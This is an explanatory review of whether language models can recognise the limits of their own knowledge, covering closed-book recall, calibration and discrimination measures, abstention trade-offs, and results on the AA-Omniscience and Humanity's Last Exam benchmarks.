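# Can a language model state the limits of its own knowledge? Self-knowledge, prompting and calibration in answers from memory

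## What does it mean for a language model to know something?

A large language model is a neural network trained on a vast body of text to predict how text continues. Training adjusts the network's weights, which are billions of numbers, and some of the information in the text ends up stored in them. Parametric knowledge is what a model can draw from its weights, without a search engine or a document. A closed-book answer relies on that knowledge alone. Text pasted into the prompt, such as a web page or a report, is supplied context, and a model can answer from it without having learned anything about the subject beforehand.

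Closed-book answers are sometimes wrong, and a wrong one can read exactly like a right one. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, offer a typical hard case: which US television station first broadcast the Canadian reality series *To Serve and Protect*? The question is short and has one right answer, but the subject is obscure. A model without search can signal a limit here in four ways:

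- It can abstain, by replying "I don't know". (Refusing a harmful request is a different matter, since a model may refuse something it could answer perfectly well.)
- It can name a station and give a probability of being right, say 60%. This is its stated confidence.
- It can name a station and hedge in words, with "I think" or "possibly".
- It can name the date at which its knowledge ends.

When a model abstains, the user gets no answer, even if the model would have been right. When it gives a probability or a hedge, the user still gets the answer, marked as doubtful, though a hedge is vaguer than a probability. The model's training cutoff date matters for a question about last month's election, but it doesn't help with one about *To Serve and Protect*, which first aired years before any current model's cutoff.

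### How facts get into a model

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tracked how a small model learned facts from biographies of invented people. Each person had six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer, none of which could be deduced from the others. The model first learned the overall statistics, such as how common each birthplace was. Its performance then stalled, and the stall lasted longer when the data contained more people. During the stall, the model formed the internal circuits that link a name to stored details. It began to attach particular facts to particular people only after the stall. The test sentences used wordings that the model had not seen for the person in question, so a correct completion showed that it had learned the fact and not just memorized a sentence.

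As soon as the model learned facts about individuals, it also began to make overconfident predictions about people who were not in its training data.

A model at this stage only continues text. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and behave as an assistant, and developers can also use this step to reward or penalise an "I don't know". Post-training does not seem to change where the model stores facts. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, 2025) compared models before and after post-training and found the same storage locations, although the model adapts its representations of the facts and develops some new ones.

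The last ingredient is the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer or operator gives the model before the user's first message. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command in which models should follow applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. System prompts often address the limits of the model's knowledge. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) puts the model's reliable knowledge cutoff at the end of June 2026 and instructs it, when it has no real basis for a name or figure, to say that it doesn't know. A model that gives its cutoff date may therefore be repeating its instructions.

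A system prompt can also supply facts. Anthropic's system prompt for Claude Opus 5, published on 30 October 2026, includes a notice that the company suspended access to two other models that June, and states that Claude knows this only from the notice. Claude could therefore answer questions about the suspension correctly without any information about it in its weights.

### Stored, recalled, and judged correctly

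When people say that someone knows the capital of France, they usually mean that the fact is in her memory, that she can produce it when asked, and that she can tell she will get it right. In a language model, some of these can be true without the others.

A language model can store a fact and still fail to recall it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that may correctly answer that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, yet fail when asked which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. The weights hold the link between the two names, but the reversed question does not retrieve it. Calderon and colleagues count a fact as encoded if the model can reproduce it when given text similar to that from which it learned the fact, and as known only if the model answers correctly across different phrasings and in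 both directions. By these standards, the strongest models in the study, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had encoded 95–98% of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, but could not recall 25–33% of the facts unless they first generated some intermediate text, or thinking.

A different definition drops the requirement that the model produce the answer at all. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, collect right and wrong answers to a question, pair every right one with every wrong one, and use information from the model to score them:

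knowledge of a question = pairs in which the right answer scores higher ÷ all pairs

A model's knowledge of a fact can be scored as the share of pairs in which it ranks a right answer above a wrong one. Two right wordings and three wrong answers make six pairs, so a model that orders five of them correctly scores 5/6. The ranking can come from the probabilities the model gives to each answer's words, or from a probe, a small classifier trained to read information from the model's internal activations. In three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, measured knowledge was 40% higher on average with the probe than with the probabilities. For 9% of about 1,700 questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced that answer once in 1,000 attempts. The probe had been trained on other questions, so it had not simply learned these answers.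 Whether such a fact counts as known is partly a matter of definition, but it is of practically no use to someone asking the model questions in a chat.

That leaves the ability to tell in advance whether an answer will be right. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, take their title from the psychology of memory. They put a question to the model, ask whether it can answer correctly, and compare the yes or no with the answer it actually gives. A "yes" before a wrong answer is an illusion. A "no" before a right one is an omission. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, answered 67.2% of 1,000 trivia questions correctly. Its omission rate was 12.2% and its illusion rate 68.3%, which works out roughly as follows:

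| | Answer right | Answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model judged that it could answer | 590 | 224 |
| Model judged that it could not | 82 | 104 |

In the 82 cases, the model could produce the fact but wrongly predicted that it couldn't. In the 104, it correctly predicted that it would fail, though some of those facts may still be in the weights even if the model couldn't retrieve them. Questions about events after training ended are a clearer case, because the weights hold nothing to recall and "I don't know" is correct.

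Training can also push answering and self-judgement in opposite directions. Fu and colleagues measure self-judgement by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen question the model gets right receives a higher score than a randomly chosen one it gets wrong. A perfect judge scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. When they trained seven open models on additional facts, accuracy rose in all seven and AUROC fell in six. In the worst case, Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy rose from 39% to 51% while AUROC fell from 0.739 to 0.519, almost to chance. When they trained the smallest model only on the yes/no judgement, its accuracy fell from 20% to 6% and its AUROC rose from 0.519 to 0.732. These models are far weaker than current frontier systems, so the rates will not carry over, but the results establish that a model can gain one ability while losing the other.

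A model can judge itself before or after it has an answer. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, introduced the names still used for these judgements: P(IK), for "I know", before answering, and P(True) for a proposed answer. The later judgement tends to be better, though how much better depends on the task. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 did no better than chance at predicting which mathematics problems it would get right (AUROC 0.500), but after solving them it distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones fairly well (0.791). For factual recall the gains were modest. A plausible reason is that working through a problem generates evidence about whether the solution is correct, while recalling a name generates little such evidence.

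### Calibration and discrimination

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) defines a model as calibrated if a fraction *p* of the answers it gives with confidence *p* are correct. For example, a model that gives ten answers with 80% confidence in each is calibrated if eight are right, overconfident if five are right, and underconfident if all ten are right. Calibration is a property of a set of answers rather than of any single answer, and in practice it takes hundreds of answers to assess.

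The usual summary figure is the expected calibration error. To compute it, researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. Suppose a model gives five answers at 90% confidence, of which three are right, and five at 50%, of which two are right. The gaps are 30 and 10 percentage points, so the error is 20 points, or 0.20.

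A model that assigns 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time has a calibration error of zero. A user with ten of its answers can expect about four to be wrong, but can't tell from the confidence which ones. Yona and colleagues use this case to distinguish calibration from discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. This model has no discrimination, so its AUROC is 0.5.

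A model's confidence can also discriminate between right and wrong answers without being calibrated. If a model attaches 95% to every right answer and 90% to every wrong one, its confidence separates them perfectly, but a user who trusted the 90% would be badly misled. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) uses two answers, one right and one wrong, to illustrate both cases and show that neither property implies the other.

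Researchers disagree about whether calibration or discrimination should take priority. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC, which measures discrimination, less useful for deployment because it ignores whether stated confidence matches accuracy. Yona and colleagues would put discrimination first, because a model has to distinguish its errors from its correct answers before it can withhold them. Calibration seems more important for a reader who sees one answer with one confidence score, but it is also easier to fix. Anyone with a record of past results can replace scores of 95 and 90 with the accuracy observed at each, but this can't separate right answers from wrong ones if they all scored 60.

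### Coverage and risk

Confidence becomes a decision once there is a threshold below which the model abstains. Two numbers then describe the result. Coverage is the share of questions the model answers. Risk is the share of wrong answers among those it answered. Here is one invented model, with the same 100 questions and two thresholds:

| Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Coverage | Risk |
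|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 63 | 27 | 10 | 90% | 30% |
| High | 45 | 5 | 50 | 50% | 10% |

The weights, and the facts in them, are the same in both rows. The higher threshold prevented 22 wrong answers but also suppressed 18 right ones. It is the better choice only if the harm from a wrong answer is more than about four-fifths (18 ÷ 22) of the benefit from a right one. That is likely for questions about drug doses and less likely for a pub quiz.

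A single score can't show how a model trades answering more questions against making fewer errors. In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) imagine a cautious model that attempts only 5% of the questions and gets 99% of those right, and a bolder one that attempts 80% and gets 90% of those right. Out of all the questions, the bolder model answers more correctly (72% against 4.95%) but also more incorrectly (8% against 0.05%), so it looks more knowledgeable but less safe. These figures don't show which model is better at choosing when to abstain, because the bolder one might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about. Zhang and colleagues therefore compare risk at equal coverage, when the models attempt the same share of questions.

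How many right answers a model must give up to reduce its errors depends on its discrimination, meaning how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Yona and colleagues simulated a model with an AUROC of 0.71 that was wrong on a quarter of all questions. Although the model was well calibrated, cutting its errors to 5% meant discarding 52% of its right answers. The loss was about 28% at an AUROC of 0.85 and fell below 5% only at 0.95 or higher. Published AUROCs for factual questions are mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. The exact losses would change with a different spread of confidence scores.

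### Where a confidence figure comes from

The confidence figure can come from token probabilities, agreement among repeated samples, or the model's own statement. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compares all three.

A model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole answer, so an answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 gets 0.36. Because the product tends to shrink as answers get longer, researchers often use the geometric mean instead, which is 0.6 here. Both figures depend on wording as well as fact, because the model divides probability between "Washington" and "George Washington" even when both are right.

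To measure agreement, we ask the model the same question several times. If seven replies out of ten name the same station, the confidence is 70%. This works without access to the model's probabilities, but it takes more computation, and someone has to decide which replies mean the same thing. Agreement also measures how stable an answer is rather than whether it is true, so a false answer that the model gives every time would get a confidence of 100%.

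The model's own statement is the easiest of the three to obtain, and the only one an ordinary user sees. Because the statement is generated text, a model may have well-calibrated token probabilities and still state a poorly calibrated confidence, or the reverse.

Results from these sources are hard to compare because token probabilities depend on the prompt. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five open models on four sets of questions, keeping each answer fixed and changing only the text before it. The answers' average token probability was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced them. The ranking of the answers also changed, raising AUROC from 0.568 to 0.757, compared with 0.702 for the models' stated confidence. A claim that token probabilities are better or worse than stated confidence therefore means little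 unless it specifies the prompt.

Yona and colleagues propose that the confidence a model expresses should match how stable its answers are. "I am uncertain" should mean that the model would probably give a conflicting answer if asked again. Asked about *To Serve and Protect*, a model that named a different station each time would have to hedge, but one that always named the same wrong station could answer confidently and still meet the standard.

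## How often do current models admit that they do not know?

Models differ widely in how often they admit that they do not know. On a test of specialist questions in October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon gave wrong answers to 11% of the questions it did not get right, and mostly abstained on the rest. The figure for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was about 70%, but it also answered more questions correctly than any other model on the leaderboard at the time.

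The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis introduced the test, AA-Omniscience, in November 2025. Its results are easy to misread without the details of the scoring.

### The questions and the grades

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original set of 6,000 closed-book questions, which cover 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then reworded or removed the ambiguous ones. One question is which 2020 case in the Privy Council in London dealt with remoteness of damage in contract law. The questions are meant to be so hard that only an expert would know the answers, and Jackson and colleagues checked their difficulty by testing them on models from many laboratories.

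The system prompt instructs the model to give only the answer and to be clear when it does not know, because that is better than getting the answer wrong. The results therefore show how often models abstain when told to admit that they do not know, which may be more often than in an ordinary chat. They provide little evidence about hedging or stated confidence, because the prompt leaves hardly any room for either.

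A second model then compares each reply with a reference answer and gives it one of four grades. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The reference answer is 24.8:

| Reply | Grade | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 24.8 | Correct | +1 |
| 25 | Partially correct | 0 |
| 28.0 | Incorrect | −1 |
| The model is not certain of the value | Not attempted | 0 |

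Some replies fall between these grades, so the abstentions and wrong answers include some that are partly or nearly right. If a model says it doesn't know who devised a thought experiment, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet, the grader counts the reply as an abstention, even though Ginet is right. It marks a software version given as "1.5" incorrect when the answer is "1.5.0".

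Two figures summarise the grades:

net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) ÷ all questions

hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The net score runs from −100 to 100. A score of zero means that the model gave as many wrong answers as right ones. The hallucination rate, which is the figure that most often appears in headlines, leaves out every question that the model answered correctly.

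In October 2026 Artificial Analysis moved to version 1.1, with 3,000 questions. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, it removed the 600 questions it had published and others that had become too easy, added new ones, and corrected some that were ambiguous or had errors. A different model now grades the answers. Scores on the two versions are not directly comparable.

### What a hallucination rate of 70% means

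A hallucination rate of 70% does not mean that 70% of a model's answers are wrong. The article *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* describes the rate in roughly this mistaken way, as wrong answers divided by total answers. It also gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%, which would add up to 142% if both were shares of all answers.

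On the leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.1 has an accuracy of 68% and a net score of 46. The net score is right answers minus wrong ones per 100 questions, so the model gave 22 wrong answers per 100. That is about 69% of the 32 questions it failed to answer correctly. Of the 90 answers that were clearly right or wrong, about 76% were right.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered 61.6% of questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 49.8%, which by the same arithmetic means 19 wrong answers per 100 questions. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% imply that it answered about 59% correctly and 5% wrongly.

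| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Hallucination rate | Net score | Right, among right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69% | 46 | 76% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62 | 19 | 19 | 50% | 42 | 76% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 37 | 11% | 54 | 93% |

(Because of rounding, the last row adds up to 101.)

The last column matters most for someone who has just received an answer to one of these questions. By that measure, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra are equally reliable, although their hallucination rates are about 20 points apart. GPT-6 Astra abstained more often than Fable 5.1, but it gave six fewer right answers and only three fewer wrong ones.

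A low hallucination rate can also be misleading. When the test launched, Anthropic's small model Claude 4.5 Haiku had one of the lowest rates, 26%, but its accuracy was only 16%. It therefore failed 84 questions in 100 and gave wrong answers to about 22 of them, so its answers were more often wrong than right. Fable 5.1 had a rate of 73% on the same version of the test, but about 74% of its answers were right.

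The hallucination rate can even rise because a model has improved. For example, a hypothetical model that answers 60 questions correctly and 20 wrongly, and abstains on 20, has a rate of 20 ÷ 40, or 50%. If it then learns the answers to ten of the questions it had abstained on, it has 70 right answers, the same 20 wrong ones and 10 abstentions. Its rate rises to 20 ÷ 30, or 67%, although no user is worse off.

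Something like this may have happened with OpenAI's latest models. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, a hallucination rate of 59%, and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol a rate of 55%. GPT-6 Astra's rate was 50%. But GPT-6.2 Astra was second in accuracy only to Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's newest model. If that ranking included Fable 5.1, GPT-6.2 Astra answered more than 68% of the questions correctly and less than 19% incorrectly, which is about the same share of wrong answers as GPT-6 Astra gave.

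These figures do not measure how often a model is wrong about everyday matters, because the test questions are deliberately hard. The hallucination rate is best read as describing what a model does when it does not know the answer. A model that could answer 97 of 100 ordinary questions would give only about two wrong answers even at a hallucination rate of 70%, because the rate applies only to the other three questions. The rate on easier questions might also be different.

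### What caution costs

Gemini 4 Carbon has the best net score in the table, but whether it is the best choice depends on how much a user minds wrong answers. Compared with Fable 5.1, it gives about 9 fewer right answers per 100 questions and about 17 fewer wrong ones. A wrong answer lowers the net score by as much as a right answer raises it, which favours Carbon. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version could halve the penalty. Fable 5.1 would then score 68 − 11 = 57 and Carbon about 56, which is nearly level, and an even smaller penalty would put Fable 5.1 ahead.

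Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate on version 1.1, at 4%. It is not among the three models with the best net scores listed by Artificial Analysis, the third of which scored 46, so its own net score is at most 46. Together, these figures imply that Argon gave few wrong answers but answered at most about 48% of the questions correctly.

A model can achieve a low hallucination rate by declining to answer nearly every question, but that makes it useless. On a leaderboard that Artificial Analysis published for the original questions in autumn 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. The net score has the same weakness in a milder form. As Jackson and colleagues point out, a model that abstained on every question would score 0, which would have put it fourth of the 36 models at launch.

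That was mainly because the others did so badly. Models were rarely too cautious. No model at launch answered more than 39% of the questions correctly, yet all but one attempted at least 65% of them, and the remaining model attempted 42%.

These results don't establish that Carbon is better than Fable 5.1 at recognising what it doesn't know, because each model appears at only one level of caution. To match Carbon, Fable 5.1 would have to drop 17 of its 22 wrong answers while losing no more than 9 of its 68 right ones, and whether it could do so depends on its discrimination. Comparing the models' risk at equal coverage would settle the question, but that requires a confidence score for every answer, which AA-Omniscience doesn't collect.

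For the same reason, accuracy on this test does not measure knowledge alone. If Carbon had guessed on the questions it declined to answer, it would presumably have got some of them right.

### A year of results

When Artificial Analysis launched the test, only three models had a net score above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus scored highest, at 4.8, with 36% of its replies right and about 31% wrong. GPT-5 got slightly more right, 39%, but its hallucination rate was 81%, so about 49% of its replies were wrong and its net score was around −10.

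The best scores then rose quickly. The table lists the leaders at launch, in spring 2026 (from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*), in autumn 2026 shortly before the questions changed, and on version 1.1.

| Leaderboard | Best net score | Best accuracy | Lowest hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 4.8 (Claude 4.1 Opus) | 39% (Grok 4, GPT-5) | 26% (Claude 4.5 Haiku) |
| Spring 2026 | 33 (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) | 57% (GPT-5.5) | 17% (Grok 4.20) |
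| Autumn 2026 | 44 (GPT-6 Astra) | 67% (Claude Fable 5.1) | 1% (MiniCPM5-1B) |
| October 2026, version 1.1 | 54 (Gemini 4 Carbon) | 68% (Claude Fable 5.1) | 4% (Gemini 4 Argon) |

A different model leads in every column of every row, apart from the joint leaders in accuracy at launch. The most accurate models have not been the ones that guess least often.

Much of the improvement came from greater knowledge. On the original questions, the hallucination rate rose from about 48% for Claude 4.1 Opus to 73% for Fable 5.1, so by that measure Anthropic's best models became worse at abstaining. But the share of all replies that were wrong fell from about 31% to 24%, because the newer model could answer far more of the questions.

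A net score can hide changes in how a model answers, as it did between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2%, while the hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. As shares of all questions, right answers rose by 1.8 points and wrong answers by about 1.8 points, and the net score did not change. Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions and abstained on the other 6.6%. It failed to answer 32.8% correctly, so it admitted that it did not know on about one in five of the questions it failed.

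Other Claude models changed in the same direction. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Opus 5 gained 7 points in net score over Opus 4.8, but that its hallucination rate rose 14 points to 50%. In its own closed-book tests, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1, which had a net score of 0.57, abstained less than Mythos 5 and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones.

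OpenAI's models moved in the opposite direction, at least for a while. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that the hallucination rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 points. This is good evidence that a laboratory can make its models abstain far more without an overall loss of right answers. Some of the extra abstentions may still have replaced right answers, because GPT-6 Astra may know more than GPT-5.6 Sol and might have gained more than 4 points if it had kept guessing.

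Google's change was the largest. Gemini 3 Pro Preview gave wrong answers to 88% of the questions it did not answer correctly, and Gemini 4 Carbon to 11%. The two figures come from different versions of the test, but the new questions are unlikely to explain such a large gap, because Fable 5.1's rate was around 70% on both versions.

The Claude scores can include replies from another model, because Anthropic reroutes requests that its safety filters flag. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5, this happened in about 8% of tasks across all its benchmarks, mostly on scientific questions, including some from AA-Omniscience. The effect on the hallucination rate is unclear.

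Across 86 models, net scores on the public and private parts of version 1.1 differed by only 0.2 points on average, so there is less reason to worry that laboratories have trained their models on the published questions.

### Do larger or more accurate models abstain better?

Larger models know more, but they don't reliably abstain better. Jackson and colleagues compared models with openly available weights (parameters), whose sizes are public, and found that accuracy rose clearly with size while the hallucination rate did not consistently fall. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B V2, with 9 billion parameters, had a better net score than some larger models. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reports that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which was over a year old by then, had a better net score than larger versions of the Chinese model Kimi K2 because its hallucination rate was only 51%.

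General ability does not predict results on this benchmark any better. Llama 3.1 405B trailed the frontier models of late 2025 on most others, yet it did better on this one than Kimi K2 Thinking or Grok 4 Fast.

Models with similar accuracy can also have very different hallucination rates. GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 Opus were within three points in accuracy but 33 points apart in hallucination rate. Among the strongest models of October 2026, Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon were 9 points apart in accuracy and nearly 60 in hallucination rate. These large differences suggest that abstention depends mostly on how a laboratory trains its models. Artificial Analysis blames benchmarks that don't penalize wrong answers for encouraging laboratories to produce models that attempt every question.

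A model that knows more fails fewer questions, and those it still fails are probably harder or more obscure. The hallucination rates of a strong and a weak model are therefore measured on different questions. This will make the strong model look worse or better than it is, depending on whether obscure questions are harder or easier for a model to recognise as ones it can't answer. Comparing the models only on questions that both fail would remove this problem.

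Reliability also varies by subject. At launch, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 had the best in business, and Grok 4 had the best in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Grok 4 Fast ranked sixteenth overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics. The questions are all in English, and many come from American and British sources, so the rates may not hold for questions in Hindi or about Brazilian tax law.

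## Does a model's stated confidence match its accuracy?

On hard factual questions, most current models' stated confidence is far higher than their accuracy. In a 2026 test, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 correctly answered about a third of the short factual questions in the SimpleQA dataset, and its stated confidence had an expected calibration error of 0.52. The gap is smaller on easier questions, where some models are underconfident. The best-known early study found a closer match between confidence and accuracy, but it measured confidence differently.

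### P(True) and P(IK)

In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues studied Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, mostly before any post-training. They began with multiple-choice questions, with lettered options listed in the prompt. They measured a model's confidence in an option as the probability it gave to that letter as the next token. This avoids splitting the probability between two wordings of the same answer.

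In this format, the largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of tests. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included a few solved examples. But replacing one of the answer options with "none of the above" reduced both accuracy and calibration, and even the largest model chose the new option too rarely.

Open questions have no letters to choose from, so Kadavath and colleagues turned each answer into a true-or-false question. They measured P(True) in three steps:

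1. The model answers a question, such as who was the third president of the United States.
2. A new prompt repeats the question, gives the proposed answer, and asks whether it is (A) true or (B) false.
3. The probability of "(A)" as the next token is P(True).

Without solved examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. With twenty examples, it was reasonably well calibrated. It improved further when the prompt also listed five of the model's own answers to the question before asking about one of them. A model judging "James Monroe" can then take into account that it also answered "Thomas Jefferson" twice. Listing the answers helped more when they were short than when they were long, as with computer programs. Answers that the largest model gave a P(True) above 50% were far more likely to be right than its answers in general, and filtering answers this way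 helped more as model size grew.

P(IK) requires extra training because the model has to give a probability before it has an answer. The researchers generated 30 answers to each question in TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions. If 20 were right, they added 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know" to the training data, which taught the model to predict a probability of about two-thirds. They read the prediction from a small additional output at the last token of the question.

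They then tested P(IK) on other kinds of question. The table gives the AUROC (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) and the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, so lower is better. An answer given at 80% confidence scores 0.04 if right and 0.64 if wrong. A model that always gives 50% confidence scores 0.25.

| Test of the 52-billion-parameter model | Trained on trivia only: AUROC | Brier | Trained on the first four tasks: AUROC | Brier |
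|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| School maths problems | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

Training on trivia alone carried over surprisingly well to arithmetic. P(IK) separated the problems the model could solve from those it couldn't, although the probabilities were poorly calibrated. It failed on story completion, where the model gave nearly every item a low P(IK) and its Brier score was much worse than if it had always said 50%. Broader training helped even with the school maths problems, which were in neither training set, but it also made the model overconfident on them where it had been underconfident. A P(IK) score is therefore hard to trust on kinds of questions the training didn't cover. The score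 could also reflect how hard a question is in general rather than what this particular model knows, which Kadavath and colleagues tested by comparing two models.

### What post-training did to token probabilities

Kadavath and colleagues also briefly tested models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of post-training that rewards the replies people prefer. Their token probabilities looked badly miscalibrated. This is unsurprising, because such training concentrates probability on whichever reply earns the most reward. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, add that the reward is not a proper scoring rule. Under a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, a model does best on average by giving its true probability.

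A single correction, temperature scaling, largely repaired the damage on three tests. It divides the logarithm of each option's probability by a constant, here 2.5, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Two options at 97% and 3% become about 80% and 20%. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that temperature scaling could not fix.

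Temperature scaling also doesn't change discrimination. It preserves the order of the confidence scores, so AUROC stays the same, as *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) points out. This is strictly true only with two answer options; with more, the order can change slightly. Temperature scaling also requires a set of questions with known answers and access to the token probabilities. Developers of the strongest closed models often don't provide these probabilities, so outsiders can only ask the same question many times or ask the model how sure it is.

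Early studies of models' stated confidence had mixed results. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, trained a model to state its confidence about arithmetic. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, found that models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, such as ChatGPT and GPT-4, usually stated confidence that was better calibrated than their token probabilities. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), as summarised in *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), found that stated confidence was often too high, although calibration tended to improve in more capable models.

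### How well calibrated are current models?

*A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested five commercial models on three sets of questions. SimpleQA and PopQA ask for short facts, and PopQA concentrates on obscure people and things. Humanity's Last Exam has expert-level questions, many of which require reasoning as well as recall. The researchers asked each question 50 times, took the most common answer, and averaged the model's stated confidence. Each cell gives the accuracy, then the expected calibration error of stated confidence.

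| Model | SimpleQA | PopQA | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 33.6%, 0.52 | 39.9%, 0.38 | 10.1%, 0.68 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.2%, 0.20 | 50.5%, 0.28 | 20.5%, 0.46 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.9%, 0.38 | 50.8%, 0.46 | 15.1%, 0.79 |
| Grok 4.20 (without thinking) | 22.9%, 0.61 | 40.9%, 0.43 | 6.9%, 0.73 |
| Mistral Large | 26.0%, 0.60 | 38.9%, 0.47 | 5.3%, 0.81 |

These are large errors. A model that claimed 100% confidence in every answer and got 60.9% right would have an error of 0.39, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's confidence on SimpleQA was almost as badly calibrated. Claude Opus 4.6 did much better, with an error of 0.20, compared with the 0.52 it would have had if it had always claimed 100%. The study may overstate some of the errors because it counted any reply without a readable confidence figure as 100% confident.

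The top models have improved on Humanity's Last Exam since the test first appeared. The leaderboard in Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* reports root-mean-square calibration error, which measures the gap between confidence and accuracy and gives more weight to large gaps. At first, every model had an accuracy below 10% and an error above 80 points. In November 2026, the most accurate model answered 54.8% of the questions correctly, with an error of 39 points. The next two models had nearly the same accuracy, 46.5% and 46.4%, but their errors were 20 and 51 points.

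Among older models on the leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.6 had an accuracy of 34.4% and a root-mean-square calibration error of 46 points. The figures were 31.6% and 49 points for GPT-5 Pro, 24.4% and 67 points for Kimi K2.5, and 5.7% and 83 points for Llama 4 Maverick. The average gap between confidence and accuracy can't exceed the root-mean-square error, so Opus 4.6's average confidence was at most about 80%.

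This test makes models look worse than they would on ordinary questions. Scale Labs accepted a question for human review only if several frontier models had failed it (or, for multiple choice, had done no better than chance). Models of that generation would therefore seem overconfident on the test even if they were well calibrated elsewhere. Some of the reference answers may also be wrong. According to the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*, an investigation by the research organisation FutureHouse suggested in July 2025 that the answers to around 30% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong.

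### Hard questions and easy ones

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study of 11 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, found an average confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79%. The models were overconfident about logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, of which they solved 58.6%, but all except the smallest model were underconfident on easier science trivia and reading comprehension.

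People show the same pattern, which psychologists call the hard–easy effect. It arises whenever confidence changes too little with difficulty. For example, if a model's accuracy falls from 95% on easy questions to 40% on hard ones, but its confidence falls only from 90% to 70%, it is 5 points underconfident on the easy questions and 30 points overconfident on the hard ones.

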